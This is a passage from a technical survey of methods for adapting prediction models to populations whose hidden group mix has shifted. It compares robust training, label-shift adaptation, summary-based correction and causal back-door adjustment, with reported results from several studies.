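The alternatives to proxy-based adaptation differ mainly in how much they require from the new population:

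| Approach | Training data | New population | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Recorded groups | Nothing | Limited error in the worst group |
| Invariant prediction | Several environments | Nothing | One rule that holds in every environment |
| Linear model with proxies | One or two proxies | Nothing, or averages of the proxy | Limited error for shifts up to a chosen size |
| Label-shift adaptation for label–group pairs | Recorded groups | Unlabelled cases | Correct predictions after the pairs change in frequency |
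| Bayesian linear prediction | Several labelled populations | Unlabelled cases | Intervals that contain the truth at a stated rate |
| Subgroup summaries | Labelled cases | Subgroup averages, including outcomes | Lower error on average |
| Online re-mixing | Labelled cases over time | The outcome after each prediction | Predictions that follow a changing mix |
| A few labelled test cases | Labelled cases | Labels for a sample | Detection of changes that unlabelled data can't show |

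### With no information about the new population

A mixture of experts can also produce a robust prediction, as Honda, Oka and colleagues show in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*. They train several experts on a language task and encourage each to rely on different patterns in the text. At test time they ignore the learned gate and score each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it. They then choose the label with the highest score.

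One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often do this by counting shared words, and the HANS test set contains sentences where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. The language model BERT scored 55.2% on HANS, and the pessimistic rule raised accuracy to 67.2%. On a similar test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 55.7%. On familiar data, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.0% for the first task and from 91.5% to 83.8% for paraphrases.

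In the running example, the same rule would give "yes", because the lowest probability for "yes" is 0.2 and the lowest for "no" is 0.1. That answer is wrong for 64% of these patients at hospital Q. The rule guarantees only that the answer is right at least 20% of the time in either group, which is a weak guarantee when the experts' predictions differ this much.

Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, let the developer choose how much robustness to buy. They assume linear relations and a continuous hidden variable with noisy proxies, and fit coefficients γ by minimising

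$$E\big[(Y-\gamma^\top X)^2\big]+\lambda\,E\Big[\big(E[Y-\gamma^\top X\mid S]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalises errors that the proxy could have predicted, since these would grow if the hidden variable shifted. If Z were recorded and used in place of S, the fitted model would minimise the worst-case error over all shifts that multiply the mean square of Z by up to 1+λ. With a single proxy, the limit drops to 1+λρ, where ρ is the fraction of the proxy's variance that comes from Z. For example, with λ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the model is protected against a threefold increase in the mean square of Z instead of a sixfold one.

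The developer can't determine ρ from one proxy, and so can't tell how much protection the model has. Two proxies with independent noise restore the full guarantee. The eigenvector method also needs a second auxiliary variable.

Oberst and colleagues tested both approaches on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth, with temperature as the proxy. In 11 of 20 cases, cross-validation chose λ = 0, which reduces the robust model to ordinary regression. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for ordinary regression and 0.531 for the robust model. An adapted model that also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season had an error of 0.525 and beat ordinary regression in eight of the nine cases. Adapting therefore doubled the improvement over ordinary regression, although it was still small.

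They also argue that full invariance can be undesirable even when achievable, because it lowers accuracy whenever the test population resembles the training population.

### With unlabelled cases

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) compared robust training directly with adaptation in *Beyond Invariance*. To adapt, they treated each combination of label and group as a single class and applied label-shift methods. They trained a calibrated classifier to predict the combination. They then used expectation-maximisation on unlabelled test cases to estimate how often each combination occurred, re-weighted the classifier's output accordingly, and summed over the groups.

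The method assumes that P(X|Y,Z) stays the same while P(Y,Z) changes. Latent shift is the special case in which P(Y|Z) also stays the same. The method can handle some changes that the two-step methods cannot, such as a disease becoming more common within one income group without changing its symptoms. But it needs training data that records the groups, and features that distinguish every combination of class and group.

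The next table gives their results on four standard datasets. In the first, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, and the group is sex. In Waterbirds, the group is the background. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the group is whether negation words appear. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the group is whether they mention minorities. "Largest share" is the share of the most common combination in the training data and in the test data, and "worst" is accuracy on the worst combination.

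| Dataset | Largest share | Average, ordinary | Average, worst-group training | Average, adapted | Worst, ordinary | Worst, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 68.2% | 79.7% |

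Worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst combination by 2 to 12 points and lowered average accuracy by up to 3.5 points. Adaptation raised average accuracy only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where the largest combination became much rarer. On CivilComments, the largest combination became even more common, and ordinary training beat adaptation by 3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had learned features suited to that combination.

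Another test used 224,316 chest X-rays to predict fluid around the lungs, with sex as the group. Sex and disease were strongly linked in the training data, and the link varied across 21 test populations. Adaptation did better than the invariant methods when sex and disease were related in the test population, and about equally well when they were unrelated. An invariant model doesn't use this relation, which would improve its predictions whenever the relation is known. However, the differences between populations were created artificially.

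Sun and colleagues got good results on the four standard datasets even with up to 90% of the training group labels missing. They filled in the missing labels with a model trained on the cases whose group was known. The experiment was preliminary, but it supports hospitals asking a sample of patients about their income before turning to methods for entirely hidden groups.

*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) uses unlabelled test cases to produce prediction intervals. Its linear model has one set of coefficients for the causal effects of the features and another for the influence of hidden confounders. The data can separate the two sets if the training populations differ enough in their average features. Otherwise, the estimates move towards the prior instead of becoming unstable.

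In simulations, intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time did so 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 80% to 91% for ordinary regression. The method also reached 95% coverage when predicting body mass index in Madrid from data on Spain's coastal provinces. But coverage doesn't measure width, and very wide intervals would also contain the truth. More importantly, the method assumes that the hidden variables have the same distribution everywhere, whereas under latent shift that distribution changes. The method suits a new population whose features have changed for other reasons.

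### With outcomes from the new population

Even one published average can help a developer estimate the mix. Suppose the developer knows that 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 have the disease. If hospital Q reports that 48% of its patients have the disease, then group 2 must make up 60% of its patients, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) presents SAGE, a method that adapts a model without assuming hidden groups. SAGE takes counts, average features and average outcomes for recorded subgroups of the new population. It uses these averages to estimate the direction in which the model's coefficients should move, then moves them a single step. The step is longer when the shift looks large compared with the noise in the summaries.

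They predicted blood lead levels in an American health survey from data at least ten years older or newer, with summaries by race. The average squared error fell from 0.107 to 0.074 when the summaries came from 800 people, and to 0.085 when they came from 10. They also predicted Medicare payments in seven Midwestern states from Californian records, using summaries of 80 records per state. SAGE reduced the error by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but it made almost no difference in Missouri and Indiana.

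These gains are larger than those in the pollution study, though the datasets are too different for a fair comparison. One likely reason is that the summaries include outcomes, so they can show a change in the relation between features and outcome that would not be visible in unlabelled files. The theory behind the step size assumes that the shift is made up of many small random changes, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler's own diagnostics showed that this was only partly true of the blood lead and Medicare data.

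Individual labels are more flexible. If a developer gets labels for n of hospital Q's patients who have features x, the observed disease rate has a standard error of 0.48/√n. Two labels are enough to give this rate a smaller expected squared error than the original prediction of 0.76, and 12 are enough to beat the compromise of 0.5. The adapted prediction has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which took 1,000 training patients with those features. Matching it would require about 92 labels.

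Few hospitals could label that many patients for every x, so it makes more sense to use labels to estimate quantities that all patients share. If the experts are correct, 200 randomly chosen labels estimate group 2's share with a standard error of 5 points. A good detector achieved a standard error of 3.6 points with 400 unlabelled files, which cost much less. The labels are therefore more useful for checking whether the experts are still correct than for estimating the mix.

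*Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (Matsuno, 2025) addresses a setting where every outcome becomes known soon after the prediction. The method first learns several predictors and a gate from past data, without recorded groups or proxies. As new outcomes arrive, it adjusts only the mixing weights. The predictors stay fixed, as they do when a two-step method adapts to a new hospital.

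Matsuno tested the method on six regression datasets, reordering the records to simulate a changing mix. Compared with the best of five other methods, its total squared error was 67.4% lower on one dataset, 57.1% lower on another, not clearly different on three, and 20.5% higher on the last. The method is better suited to tasks where outcomes are known quickly, such as daily demand forecasts, than to diagnoses that take months to confirm.

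### Evidence from practice

Text classification is the closest practical relative of the hospital problem, because institutions write their records differently and treat different patients. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes earlier work by Landeiro and Culotta that used back-door adjustment, a method from causal inference, on text. It averages the experts using the overall group shares instead of each patient's group posterior:

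$$\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

This protects against changes in how the label is related to the group, but it requires the group to be recorded in the training data. The 2017 paper is an attempt to remove that requirement. It also discusses Kuroki and Pearl's use of proxies, but doesn't adopt their method because it doesn't scale to text, where X has very many dimensions.

Back-door adjustment would not help in the running example. It gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, which is even further from the correct 0.36 than the original prediction. It discards the features' information about the group and keeps using hospital P's shares, even though those shares have changed.

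*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applied the method to clinical notes from several institutions, treating each institution as a group. Adjustment generally made the classifiers more robust, but the benefit depended on how the researchers represented the text, how strongly they penalised large coefficients, and which institution's share of positive cases increased.

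A follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023), extends the tests to representations from large language models. It creates the shift by choosing how many positive and negative texts from each of two sources go into the training and test sets, then measures how strongly performance depends on the size of the shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides software for such tests. In these studies, the source of each text is known and its relation to the label changes, whereas under latent shift the group is hidden and its relation to the label stays the same.

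The evidence for the two-step methods comes from synthetic or semi-synthetic data, and even the census tests used shifts that the researchers created. The studies of blood lead, Medicare payments, pollution and body mass index used naturally occurring differences between years, states, seasons and provinces. However, these tests were retrospective, and none included a two-step method for comparison.
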